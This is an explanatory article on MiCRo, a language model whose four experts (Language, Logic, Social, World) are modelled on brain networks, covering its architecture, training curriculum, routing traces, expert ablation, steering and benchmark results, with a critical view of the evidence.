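# The Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, a language model with experts modelled on brain networks

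## How the model is built from four brain networks

The Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners (MiCRo) is a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Most language models send every word through the same long stack of computations, which makes it hard to tell what each part of the stack does. MiCRo has four parallel modules, called experts, at each level of the stack, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Each expert is modelled on a well-studied network in the human brain.

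Functional specialization, a term from neuroscience, means that separate parts of a brain or model each serve one kind of task. MiCRo is an attempt to build this into a language model. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, claim three advantages. Switching an expert off hurts performance in that expert's domain, which makes the model easier to interpret. Users can steer its answers by favouring one expert over another. The model also matches or beats comparable models on reasoning tests and in how closely its behaviour resembles that of people.

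### Authors and versions

Badr AlKhamissi, a PhD candidate at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, led the research. Martin Schrimpf, a senior author of the paper, supervised it jointly with Antoine Bosselut. Schrimpf's own research compares models with brains. He started EPFL's NeuroAI Lab in 2023 and, according to The Transmitter's profile *Martin Schrimpf*, initiated Brain-Score, a platform that rates models by how well they match neural and behavioural data. In Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain* (2025), he described a "huge opportunity" in using AI models to explain the brain. In his 2025 seminar slides, he also gave the converse aim of using neuroscience to explain AI. MiCRo is part of both efforts. EPFL's announcement of the model quotes only AlKhamissi.

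*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), by AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, first appeared as a preprint on 16 June 2025. It described two versions of the model, which started from Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, small open models with about a billion parameters each (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers had not yet compared MiCRo with human behaviour or brain recordings, and they listed this among the limitations. A heavily revised version, dated 15 October 2025, added a comparison with human behaviour and three more base models: Llama-3.2-3B and two much smaller SmolLM2 models, with 135 million and 360 million parameters. The neuroscientist Greta Tuckute, of Harvard and MIT, also joined as an author. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, published the paper in 2026.

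### The four networks

The model's project page, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), gives a short description of each network and of the expert it inspired.

The language network processes written and spoken words and is not involved in tasks such as mathematics or music. MiCRo's Language expert is modelled on this network.

The Logic expert is modelled on the multiple demand network, which handles many kinds of reasoning and problem-solving. This network becomes more active as a task gets harder, and researchers have linked it to general intelligence. Neuroscientists find it by giving people easy and hard versions of the same task, such as simple and difficult equations, and looking for the regions that respond more to the hard version.

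The Social expert is modelled on the theory of mind network, which is active when people work out what others think and feel, as they must to recognize sarcasm or show empathy.

The default mode network is active when people daydream, recall memories, or imagine the future. It helps connect ideas over time, such as when someone follows a long story. It inspired the World expert, but much of that expert's training material was general knowledge, so it matches its brain network less closely than the other experts match theirs.

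### Four copies of every block

AlKhamissi and colleagues started with pretrained language models and rebuilt them. These models are transformers, as are nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The attention step and feed-forward network together form a transformer block. After the last layer, an output head converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

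A common technique, the mixture of experts (MoE), usually copies only the feed-forward network in a layer, and all the layer's experts share one attention step. MiCRo instead has four copies of the entire block, including attention, which AlKhamissi and colleagues call a mixture of blocks (MoB). The code behind their demo on the model-sharing site Hugging Face loads the same pretrained weights into all four copies, so any difference between the Logic and Social experts comes from later training.

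Each layer also has a router, a small network that picks the expert for each token. In the demo code the router consists of two matrices, W₁ and W₂, applied one after the other to the token's vector h:

s = W₂W₁h

The result s holds four scores, one per expert. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into positive weights that add up to one:

p(e) = exp(s(e)) / Σ exp(s(j)), where the sum runs over the four experts.

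The two matrices have no nonlinearity between them, so they are equivalent to a single linear map. Each expert's score measures how far the token's vector points in a direction the router has learned for that expert. MiCRo uses top-1 routing, which sends the token only to the expert with the highest weight.

In an example from EPFL's announcement, Emma wants to split a dinner bill of 60 francs among three friends, but she knows that one of them, Jake, has lost his job and is too proud to admit that money is tight. Suppose the router in some layer gives the token "proud" a weight of 0.7 for Social and 0.1 for each of the other experts. The Social copy of the block then processes that token, while the same layer may send "60" to the Logic copy.

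When the Social expert processes "proud", it has to draw on "Jake" and "job", even if the router sent those tokens to other experts. In attention, each token has a key, a vector that later tokens can be matched against, and a value, which carries the information to pass on. The current token produces a query, and the better that query fits an earlier token's key, the more of that token's value goes into the current vector. In MiCRo, every expert computes its own keys and values for every token in the text, including tokens that the router sent elsewhere. The Social expert therefore attends to all the earlier tokens in the sentence, using its own keys and values for each.

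The Social copy's feed-forward network then computes a new vector, which goes to the next layer. Another router there scores the token again and may send it to a different expert.

This arrangement roughly quadruples the parameters in the model's blocks. The full model grows somewhat less, because the experts share the output head and the table that turns tokens into vectors. The number of parameters active for any one token stays close to the base model's, since the token still passes through one block per layer. But the three experts that are not chosen must still compute a key and a value for the token, and the store of past keys and values kept during generation becomes four times as large. The demo code saves computation only while it generates text token by token. When it reads a prompt, it can run all the experts over the whole text and then keep only the outputs the routers selected.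 A more efficient implementation could avoid most of this extra computation.

### Stage 1: giving each expert its domain

Nothing in four identical copies would make them divide the work the way human brain networks do. AlKhamissi and colleagues impose that division through a three-stage training curriculum. Stage 1 has by far the largest effect for its size. It uses 3,055 examples, which the researchers drew from existing datasets and sorted by expert.

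| Expert | Examples | Material | Answers from o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1,027 | Mathematics (627), logic problems (200), physics (200) | 300 |
| Social | 1,028 | Mixed social reasoning (531), theory of mind (328), pragmatics such as irony and metaphor (169), emotion detection (100) | All |
| World | 1,000 | Biology and chemistry (200), physical common sense (200), world-building (200), factual questions (100), spatial reasoning (100), reasoning about time (100), cause and effect (100) | 600 |

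(The Social figures in the October 2025 version add up to 1,128, a hundred more than the total that it gives. The overall count of 3,055 rests on the lower number.)

Many of the source datasets give only a question and an answer, without the reasoning. For these, the researchers had o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, write step-by-step solutions. o1 supplied the answers for nearly two thirds of the examples. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then assigned each phrase in the answers to one of the four experts, following a prompt that described the corresponding brain networks. Every token in a phrase was given that phrase's label.

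This is why the table has no row for the Language expert. It has no dataset of its own in this stage and learns from the phrases GPT-4o labelled as language across all the answers. For the same reason, a single answer can train several experts. A solution to Emma's problem would contain a phrase about dividing 60 by three and another about Jake's pride, and their labels would assign them to different experts.

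In Stage 1, the routers are not used. Each token goes to the expert that matches its label, so a token labelled Social goes through the Social expert. The training task is still to predict the next token, but each expert learns mainly from one kind of text, and the four experts, which started as copies, begin to differ.

Neuroscience influences the model only at this step. It supplied the four categories and the descriptions in GPT-4o's prompt, and GPT-4o did the sorting. Training uses no brain recordings. Earlier researchers had already trained experts on datasets labelled by domain, and AlKhamissi and colleagues say their method would work for any meaningful partition, such as one by technical field or natural language. They also suggest a possible fifth expert for intuitive physics, following recent evidence of a separate brain network for it. It is unclear whether anyone could add one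 without retraining the whole model.

### Stage 2: training the routers

GPT-4o doesn't label tokens when the model is in use, so the routers have to learn to assign tokens to experts without labels. In Stage 2, the researchers freeze the rest of the model and train the routers on the same 3,055 examples.

For this stage they relax top-1 routing. Each token goes to the two experts with the highest weights, call them a and b, and the layer blends their outputs:

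output = w · (output of a) + (1 − w) · (output of b), where w = p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)).

The blend makes it possible to train the router. If a little more of expert a would have improved the prediction, training can raise a's score and lower b's. The demo code contains no training target besides next-token prediction. This suggests that the routers are not trained directly on GPT-4o's labels, and that they learn to favour the Social expert on social text because that expert has become better at predicting it.

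### Stage 3: does the division last?

Stage 3 is conventional instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The researchers unfreeze the whole model and train it on 939,000 examples from Tülu-3, an open general-purpose collection. That is about 300 times as many examples as in the earlier stages. The examples have no labels, and no rule requires tokens to keep going to the expert that matches their topic. One could reasonably expect this training to erase the slight specialization begun in the earlier stages.

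AlKhamissi and colleagues tested checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter Llama version from throughout Stage 3 on questions meant to engage a particular expert. The share of tokens routed to each expert barely changed from the start of the stage to the end. The researchers suggest that a brain-like division is a robust starting point and that there is no reason for later training to undo it.

The demo code suggests a more mechanical explanation that may account for part of the result. It rescales the weights of the chosen experts so that they add up to one. Training can adjust the balance between two experts, but a single expert always has a weight of one, whatever the router's score, so errors in predicting the next token provide almost no training signal to the router. If Stage 3 ran on this code with top-1 routing, the routers would have stayed almost exactly as Stage 2 left them. Tokens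 could still have changed experts, because the vectors that reach each router shift as the blocks below it change, so the stability is a real finding. But it would be weaker evidence than it appears that training tends to keep this particular division when free to reorganise the model.

Stable routing also doesn't establish that the experts still process their tokens differently, which can only be tested by switching experts off. The researchers did vary the last training stage, replacing Tülu-3 with medical instruction data in one experiment and adding a round of training on human preferences in another, but they reported accuracy for those runs, not routing.

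### Why the researchers copied attention too

Copying whole blocks is expensive, and AlKhamissi and colleagues first have to justify it against the cheaper MoE design. They put five base models through the same curriculum with shared attention, copying only the feed-forward networks. Llama-3.2-1B specialized as intended. The two smallest SmolLM2 models did so in part, but often fell back on the Language expert whatever the topic. Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest of the five, failed to specialize. (The researchers' public demo on Hugging Face offers the three MoE versions that worked at least partly, and omits the two failures.)

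They conclude from this that MoB scales better. The results fit that conclusion, but there is little evidence at larger sizes. Llama-3.2-3B is the only base model above 1.7 billion parameters that they tried in both designs, and it specialized with separate attention but not with shared attention. SmolLM2-1.7B is not among the five models for which they report a MoB version. As of the October 2025 revision, they had tested no model larger than three billion parameters, which is very small compared with the models most people use.

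### The two models for comparison

To find out what the experts contribute, AlKhamissi and colleagues compare MiCRo with two models built from the same base and fine-tuned on the same data. The dense baseline keeps the base model's single block per layer and has no experts. The MoB baseline has MiCRo's architecture, with four full blocks and a router in every layer, but is trained without the stage that gives each expert its domain. In the June 2025 version, they called the MoB baseline a model with "general-purpose experts".

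The MoB baseline is a better test of the brain-inspired part of the design than the dense baseline. It has as many parameters as MiCRo and routes tokens in the same way, so if MiCRo does better, the most likely reason is that its experts have assigned domains. A difference between MiCRo and the dense baseline could also come from the routing or from MiCRo having about four times as many block parameters.

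## Whether the experts make the model easier to interpret

A model is easier to interpret if people can work out how it reached an answer. The claim that MiCRo is easier to interpret depends on three premises: people can see which expert handled each token, the expert's name describes what it computes, and the model needs that expert for tasks in its domain. People can easily see the routing, but establishing that an expert called "Social" does social reasoning is much harder.

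### Following a token through the model

In EPFL's example of the dinner bill, three friends split 60 francs, which makes 20 each, but the prompt also hints that Emma might quietly cover the share of Jake, who has lost his job. AlKhamissi told EPFL that MiCRo sends the words about social matters to the Social expert and the numbers to the Logic expert. EPFL's public demo, the *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoner (MiCRo) Expert Routing Visualizer*, shows how the model routed the tokens of a prompt.

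A routing trace lists the experts that processed each token in each layer. The dense baseline has no such trace because it has only one block per layer. The trace is an exact record of the choices that directed the computation, whereas a language model's explanation of its own answer in words may not match the computation behind that answer.

Every layer has its own router, so a number may not go to the Logic expert at every layer. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that in five versions of MiCRo, early layers send tokens mainly to the Language expert, whatever the topic, and deeper layers send more of them to the Logic, Social and World experts. The word "proud" would probably pass through the Language expert several times before it reached the Social expert.

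Nothing in the training enforced this order. GPT-4o's labels in Stage 1 assigned each token to an expert without distinguishing between layers. AlKhamissi and colleagues compare the pattern to the brain, where the language network processes almost all verbal input before other networks work on it. A simpler explanation may be that the Language expert became the best of the four at reading text in general, because it learned from phrases in all the datasets.

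A trace can also mislead readers about which experts used a token. It shows which expert updated each token's vector, but not which earlier tokens that expert drew on, and these can include tokens the router sent to other experts. It also doesn't show how much the expert changed the vector. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) raise this last problem for ordinary MoE models in *The Expert Strikes Back*, noting that an expert may contribute almost nothing to a token the router sends it.

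### Do the names fit?

To find out whether tokens go where the names suggest, AlKhamissi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 write question-and-answer pairs, each aimed at one expert. Sample items on AlKhamissi and colleagues' poster give an idea of the four domains:

- **Language:** correct the grammar of "She go to the park every morning."
- **Logic:** solve 2x + 7 = 15.
- **Social:** explain why Sarah looked away when John asked if she was okay.
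- **World:** explain why people usually eat breakfast in the morning.

In all five models, the routers favoured the expected expert. The test is partly circular, though, because the researchers gave GPT-5 the same descriptions of the brain networks that they had given GPT-4o to label the training data. A model that had learned those descriptions would pass even if they were a poor account of logic or social reasoning. But two of the versions with shared attention failed on these items, so passing still shows that MiCRo's routers learned the intended categories and can apply them to new text.

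Existing benchmarks give a more independent check. The researchers traced the routing on up to 1,000 test items from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (school-level maths word problems), MATH (harder competition problems), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and Empathy (people's reactions to news stories). The Empathy items mainly engaged the Social expert, as expected. GSM8K is a less demanding test of the Logic expert, because 100 of that expert's training examples came from the same dataset.

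The best evidence that the experts' names fit comes from human ratings. For an earlier study of the brain's language network, Greta Tuckute and colleagues had people rate 1,000 six-word sentences on properties such as how grammatical they were and how much they concerned someone's mental state. The ratings were not based on MiCRo's categories. AlKhamissi and colleagues picked the ratings they expected to match an expert, then compared them with the average weight the routers gave each expert.

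Ratings for mental-state content correlated most strongly with the Social expert's weight in the early, middle and late layers of both Llama versions. The World expert's weight rose with ratings for physical objects and places. The Language expert's weight correlated somewhat with grammaticality and plausibility, mainly in the early layers.

None of the ratings was relevant to the Logic expert, so its name has no comparable support. Its weight mostly fell as the ratings rose, but this is weak evidence that Logic is distinct. The four weights must add up to one, so when one expert's weight rises, at least one other must fall.

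All these results concern the text an expert receives, but its name is supposed to describe what it does with that text. A router could send every sentence about feelings to one expert, and that expert could process them much as any other would. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, show why routing alone can't establish what an expert does. The routers in ordinary MoE models are linear maps, so tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts. Specialization in routing therefore reflects how the model already represents its text. The same reasoning applies to MiCRo's routers, which are also equivalent to linear maps. If the vectors for sentences about feelings already differ from those for equations, a router only needs to detect that difference to send them to different experts.

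Wang and colleagues found that the deeper layers of ordinary MoE models used nearly identical experts for inputs with unrelated meanings, whereas MiCRo's routing separates topics in the deeper layers. MiCRo's training therefore produced routing that is easier for people to interpret, regardless of what the experts do with the tokens they receive.

### What the model loses without an expert

Ablation is a more direct test of what an expert does. In EPFL's demo, a user can disable an expert, and the demo redistributes its share of the routing among the others. Under top-1 routing, each of the disabled expert's tokens would go to the remaining expert with the highest score. This tests whether another expert can replace the disabled one. Before training, any of them could have replaced it perfectly, because all four were copies of the same block.

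AlKhamissi and colleagues found that removing the Logic expert sharply lowers accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, while removing the Social expert slightly raises it. With all its experts, the version built on Llama-3.2-3B solves 57.2% of GSM8K and 13.0% of MATH. The smaller Llama version solves 34.7% and 4.6%. GSM8K gives more information about the effect of removing an expert, because the smaller model's accuracy on MATH can drop by at most 4.6 percentage points.

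The most obvious explanation for the drop in maths performance when the Logic expert is removed is that it has learned some mathematics the other experts lack. Part of the drop may also come from the number of tokens rerouted. On a maths problem, removing the Logic expert sends many tokens to experts that don't normally process them, while removing the Social expert sends few. This could hurt performance even if the Logic expert had no special skill in mathematics. Removing the busiest expert from the MoB baseline on the same problems and comparing the drops could help separate the two explanations.

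Removing the Language expert lowers performance on nearly every task, usually to the level of random guessing in the June 2025 version of the paper. AlKhamissi and colleagues again draw a parallel with the brain, where verbal input reaches the language network first. The result shows that the model depends on this expert, but it gives little reason to think that the expert's work is specifically linguistic. The Language expert handles most tokens in the early layers, so removing it spoils the input to every later layer. The model would depend on almost any expert in that position.

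The other two benchmarks, MMLU and BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), cover many kinds of problem. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the benchmarks' subtasks into four groups, one per expert, and measured how much performance in each group fell when they removed an expert. Different groups depended on different experts, but the groups did not match the experts perfectly. For example, removing the World expert also lowered performance on some of BBH's social tasks.

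AlKhamissi and colleagues reply that some tasks need more than one kind of expertise. This is plausible, since working out why someone is upset often requires knowledge of how the world works. But the same explanation could be given for almost any mismatch. A stricter test would specify in advance which experts each task needs. Human judges would be preferable for this, because GPT-4o also labelled the training data, so any peculiarity in how it classifies "social" tasks would affect both the training and the test.

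### Ordinary models divide the work too

AlKhamissi told EPFL that current language models don't show the brain's division of labour as clearly. If ordinary models already had clear divisions of their own, there would be less need to build them in. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for emergent modularity, which is functional specialization that arises in ordinary training. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language and formal, social and physical reasoning.

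For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They recorded how much each neuron's activity differed between the two problems. Then they multiplied this difference by a gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the neuron's activity would shift the model's output from one answer towards the other. The product estimates how much the neuron matters for the task. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and compared these sets across tasks.

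Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. When an algorithm grouped the tasks using only their shared neurons, the groups largely matched the four domains.

They then disrupted the top neurons for one task, replacing their activity with the values from the other problem in the pair, and tested the model on a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average if the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% if they didn't. The effect appeared in every domain, though it was much smaller for social reasoning:

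| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Accuracy loss on other tasks in that domain | Accuracy loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Han and colleagues checked whether the tasks fall into groups simply because social problems mention people and physical problems mention objects. They used GPT-2, a much older model that represents the meanings of such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2 they found a division between language and everything else but none among the three kinds of reasoning, so the finer division seems to come with the ability to reason.

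These findings weaken the premise that ordinary models are largely unstructured. They also make MiCRo's layer pattern less distinctive, because the six ordinary models also had many of their language neurons in early layers and their reasoning neurons concentrated in the middle and later ones. This order may come from how language models in general process text. It is unclear how far the findings apply to MiCRo's base models, which have at most about three billion parameters.

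Disrupting the language neurons in ordinary models barely affected reasoning, while MiCRo can do almost nothing without its Language expert. The MiCRo intervention is far larger, removing a whole expert from every layer rather than disrupting a thousandth of the neurons. Even so, the contrast suggests that MiCRo's Language expert does a good deal of general processing in addition to processing language.

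MiCRo's defenders can fairly reply to Han and colleagues that its contribution is to make a division of labour accessible, even if large models tend to develop one anyway. The modules in ordinary models are scattered neurons, and the researchers could find them only by analysing each model with carefully matched problems. MiCRo's modules have labels from the start, so a user can watch them during normal use and switch one off without any analysis.

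### Broad experts and narrow ones

Ordinary MoE models also have routers and experts, so they provide a routing trace too, but their experts have no names. Herbst and colleagues investigated whether researchers could name the experts after training. They first tested 12 models, some dense and some MoE, on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier to detect it from the activity of a few neurons. If a single neuron is enough, that neuron is probably dedicated to the concept. One neuron was often nearly enough in MoE experts, while the information was spread over more neurons in dense models.

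They then had a language model describe hundreds of experts based on the text that activated each one most. The experts specialized in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. None covered a whole field such as biology.

The neurons were most clearly dedicated to single concepts in models with sparse routing, which use only a small fraction of their experts for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 6% of its experts. Mixtral-8x7B, the least sparse MoE model in the study, uses 25% and scored noticeably lower. MiCRo also uses 25%, or one expert in four. Herbst and colleagues didn't study MiCRo, and its labelled training could make a difference. But if the same trend applies, each of its experts may still mix many functions. The training data are another reason to think so, since the Social expert alone had to learn about irony, emotions and false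 beliefs.

Other researchers are less confident that even narrow experts have a single function. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes an expert in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that responds both to words for injuries, such as "bruised", and to technical writing, including code and legal citations. A short label would leave out much of what activates this expert.

According to *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026), the sequence of experts that a token passes through is more informative than any single expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon follows different paths depending on whether it introduces a phrase, separates hours from minutes or marks a data type in Python code. MiCRo's traces also contain such paths. The smaller Llama version has 16 layers with four experts each, which allows more than four billion paths. The overall percentages for each expert don't show which paths tokens took.

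Routing can be informative even when nobody has labelled the experts. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) describes simple classifiers trained to identify six reasoning behaviours, including planning, in ordinary MoE models. Classifiers given only the routers' scores did as well as those given the model's internal vectors, with accuracy scores of 0.659 and 0.658 out of 1. MiCRo's users don't need to train such classifiers because its experts are already labelled, but the labels cover only four broad categories.

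### Inside an expert

Suppose MiCRo answered that each of Emma's friends owes 15 francs. A trace might show that the deeper layers sent "60" and "three" to the Logic expert, so that would be a reasonable place to start looking for the error. The trace wouldn't show whether the model had counted Emma as a fourth person or had divided wrongly. To find out, a researcher would have to examine the attention and the neurons within the expert, using methods like those of Han and colleagues.

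MiCRo's design does little to make the computation inside each expert easier to understand. Each expert is a full copy of a block from the base model, so it has as many neurons as the original. A researcher can use the trace to choose which of the four experts to examine, but that expert may be as hard to understand as a layer of an ordinary model.

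## Steering the model by switching experts off, and the cost in accuracy

A model is steerable if people can change how it answers without retraining it. Users normally do this with a prompt, for example by asking for a shorter or more sympathetic answer. AlKhamissi told EPFL that MiCRo's users can get this kind of effect "by intervening in the architecture itself without doing any prompting". AlKhamissi and colleagues claim in their paper's abstract that sending tokens to chosen experts gives "fine-grained control over outputs".

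### Prompts, switches and dials

A prompt changes the text the model reads. The model may follow an instruction only partly, but a user can ask for almost anything that can be put into words. For Emma's dinner bill, a user could ask for a kind reply that works out each share and doesn't mention Jake's job.

Removing an expert changes the model's computation, and no prompt can restore that expert. The remaining experts may still produce similar text, since all four went through the same instruction tuning.

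A third option is to bias the router by degrees. The simplest way would be to add a number b to one expert's score before the softmax:

p(Social) = exp(s(Social) + b) / [exp(s(Social) + b) + the sum of exp(s(j)) over the other three experts]

A positive b favours the Social expert, a negative b disfavours it, and setting b to minus infinity removes it.

Suppose a router gives the token "bill" a weight of 0.5 for Logic and 0.3 for Social, and gives "60" a weight of 0.9 for Logic and 0.03 for Social. Adding a bias b to Social's logit multiplies its weight relative to the others by exp(b). The token "bill" moves to the Social expert when exp(b) exceeds 0.5/0.3, or b is above about 0.5. For "60" to move, exp(b) must exceed 30, so b must be above about 3.4. A bias of 1 would move "bill" and leave "60" with the Logic expert. Under top-1 routing, each token still moves completely or not at all,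 but the user could adjust how many move by changing b.

In June 2025, AlKhamissi and colleagues listed this kind of biasing as future work, along with amplifying the output of chosen experts, and wrote that such interventions could lead to fine-grained control. The published abstract says MiCRo already allows fine-grained control, but the examples in the October 2025 version still remove whole experts. EPFL's public demo also lets users disable an expert but not adjust its influence.

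### The sample answers

The evidence that removing experts changes the style of an answer is a few samples. The October version has four, three from the larger Llama model and one from the smaller. For each, AlKhamissi and colleagues kept only the Language expert and one target expert, then compared how the model answered the same prompt with different target experts. They report that without the Social expert, the model becomes more analytical and its answers are coherent but lack empathy.

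One of the two samples in the June version illustrates such steering. The researchers asked the model an illogical question, once with only the Logic expert and once with only the Social expert. With the Logic expert, the model reasoned step by step and wrote some Python code. With the Social expert, it replied with a reflective question.

When only one expert remains, every token goes through it in every layer, and all the keys and values come from it too. The model is then an ordinary dense transformer, about the size of the base model. The sample therefore compares two fine-tuned versions of Llama, one trained more on mathematics and logic and the other more on social situations. Researchers could probably get a similar contrast by fine-tuning two separate models, but MiCRo can also use both experts on one prompt.

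This sample provides some evidence that is not available from routing traces. Both experts answered the same question very differently, so they must have learned to do different things.

In the other June sample, the full model sent most tokens to the Social expert and gave an empathetic answer. When the researchers removed that expert and kept the other three, the answer became more analytical. Removing a single expert is closer to how someone might use MiCRo in practice, because the model keeps most of its abilities.

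The researchers chose these samples, so we can't tell from them how often steering works. Language models usually pick words partly at random, so two answers from an unchanged model can also differ in tone. A better test would use many prompts and have people rate the answers without knowing which experts were on. It would also include answers from the full model with a short instruction such as "be analytical", to check whether removing an expert does anything a prompt can't. Removing experts from the MoB baseline would show whether the assigned domains matter.

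The October version contains no such ratings and no comparison with prompting, and AlKhamissi and colleagues don't describe any on the published paper's project page or their conference poster. They also don't report how steering affects behaviour relevant to safety, such as refusing dangerous requests. It would be useful to know whether removing the Social expert just to get better answers in mathematics also makes the model more willing to help with something harmful.

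### How fine is the control?

MiCRo needs its Language expert for nearly everything, so a user can reasonably switch off only the other three, which gives eight combinations of on and off. A user could in principle choose a different combination for each layer or token, allowing an enormous number of settings, but the researchers haven't shown how these would affect the model's answers.

Switching experts off affects the model's ability as well as its style. Keeping only the Language and Social experts might give Emma a kinder answer with the wrong share in it. She could instead use a prompt to ask for kindness and correct arithmetic, though a model this small might not manage both.

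Switching experts off has so far been shown to give only coarse control over the model, though the architecture might allow fine-grained control. There is no evidence yet that this method works better than prompting the model to behave differently.

### Steering ordinary experts

Steering through experts can also work in ordinary MoE models, whose experts have no assigned domains. *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, called Reinforcing Cognitive Experts (RICE). RICE is meant for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer and sometimes reason for too long or too little.

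RICE identifies the experts to reinforce with normalized pointwise mutual information, a statistic that measures how strongly two events go together. For events x and y, it is

nPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / (−ln p(x, y))

It equals 0 if the events are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The method then strengthens the selected experts while the model is running, without further training.

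MiCRo doesn't need such a search because its experts are already named. However, RICE reinforces experts, which is closer to the graded steering that AlKhamissi and colleagues left for later. RICE is meant to make a model reason more deeply and efficiently, while MiCRo's switches favour one domain over another.

### Better scores with one expert fewer

Removing an expert can also improve accuracy. In the June version, AlKhamissi and colleagues removed an expert that was irrelevant to mathematics and tested the model on GSM8K's maths problems. The smaller Llama version's score rose from 34.7% to 39.0%, or about 57 more correct answers out of 1,319. The OLMo version's score rose from 45.5% to 47.6%, or about 28 more.

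The researchers suggest that an irrelevant expert can interfere with more relevant ones. If so, the routers must be sending some tokens of a maths problem to an expert that handles them worse than the next choice would. The user corrects this by switching that expert off, but has to know in advance what kind of problem it is. A mixed problem like Emma's has no obvious expert to drop.

The October version also gives scores on the broader benchmarks, MMLU and BBH, with experts removed, but these are harder to interpret. Each is the best result the researchers obtained with either the full model or one expert removed, so it can never be lower than the full model's score.

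Chance alone would produce some improvement. MMLU has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, or about 250 per subject. If a model answers 45% of them correctly, its score on one subject has a standard error of about three percentage points. If removing an expert had no effect on ability and only changed which questions the model happened to get right, the best of the five versions (the full model and four with one expert missing) would usually beat the full model. The fewer questions the researchers used for each choice, the larger the improvement from chance would be.

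The dense baseline has no experts to remove, so it has only one score. The MoB baseline allows the same choice of experts to remove as MiCRo, which makes that comparison fairer. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the differences with Welch's t-tests, which don't correct for picking the best of several scores. They could solve this problem by using half of the questions to choose which expert to remove and reporting the score on the other half. The maths results are less vulnerable because anyone could have guessed beforehand that the Social expert should be removed.

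### Two experts per token

Users can also change the number of experts that process each token. Top-2 routing blends two experts, as in Stage 2 of the training. In the June version, it raised the OLMo model's GSM8K score from 45.5% to 47.7%, about as much as removing an expert did, but lowered the Llama model's score from 34.7% to 27.9%.

Over seven benchmarks, the OLMo model did best on average with two experts per token and worse with three or four. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off: more experts broaden coverage but dilute specialization. This doesn't explain why the Llama model lost accuracy with only two experts. Its blocks may never have learned to work with blended vectors, since the researchers used top-1 routing in the last stage of training, and the OLMo model may happen to work better with them.

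The result also matters for graded steering. The smoothest way to favour one expert would be to blend two experts in adjustable proportions, so that even a single token could be slightly more "social". If blending alone lowers the Llama model's accuracy by nearly seven percentage points, steering it this way would also make it less accurate.

### MiCRo against the baselines

AlKhamissi and colleagues claim that MiCRo "outperforms or matches comparable baselines" on reasoning benchmarks. The October version has results for eight benchmarks. On GSM8K, MATH, MMLU and BBH, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. These are the average scores on those four:

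| Base model | Dense baseline | MoB baseline | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 12.2% | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 18.1% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4% | 22.2% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.3% | 37.8% | 39.4% |

These models are all small and score far below the leading ones, so the figures are only useful for comparing the designs with each other. The smallest model's results are hardly useful even for that, because every version of it scores below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, which has four options per question.

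Both Llama versions of MiCRo beat the MoB baseline on average, which is the best evidence that assigning domains to the experts helps. But in the 3B version, nearly all the advantage comes from GSM8K, where MiCRo scores 57.2% and the MoB baseline 51.6%. The two are almost equal on MMLU and BBH. With SmolLM2-360M, the MoB baseline is ahead on all four benchmarks, though mostly by small margins.

MiCRo scores lower than the dense baseline on seven of the eight benchmarks with either Llama base model. Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance, such as 57.2% against 58.0% on GSM8K for the 3B version. The same model scores 45.4% against 48.6% on MMLU, where the standard errors are 0.4 points, so the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain the difference. The standard errors don't measure how much the scores would vary if the researchers trained each model again.

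In the table, dividing a Llama model into experts also appears to lower accuracy, and assigning domains to the experts appears to recover some of the loss. At one billion parameters, the MoB baseline scores 3.2 points below the dense baseline, and MiCRo recovers 2.9 of those points. At three billion, MiCRo recovers less than half of the loss. Accuracy probably falls because each token trains only one expert per layer, so each expert learns from only part of the data. Assigned domains may help because related tokens then train the same expert.

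The other four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests in which the model picks the most probable option. HellaSwag asks how a scene most plausibly continues, PIQA tests physical common sense, and ARC has an easy and a challenging set of school science questions. The researchers left these benchmarks out of their main comparison because the experts are more engaged when the model writes out its reasoning. With Llama-3.2-1B, MiCRo does noticeably worse than the dense baseline on two of them, scoring 59.6% against 64.3% on the easy ARC questions and 54.7% against 58.4% on HellaSwag.

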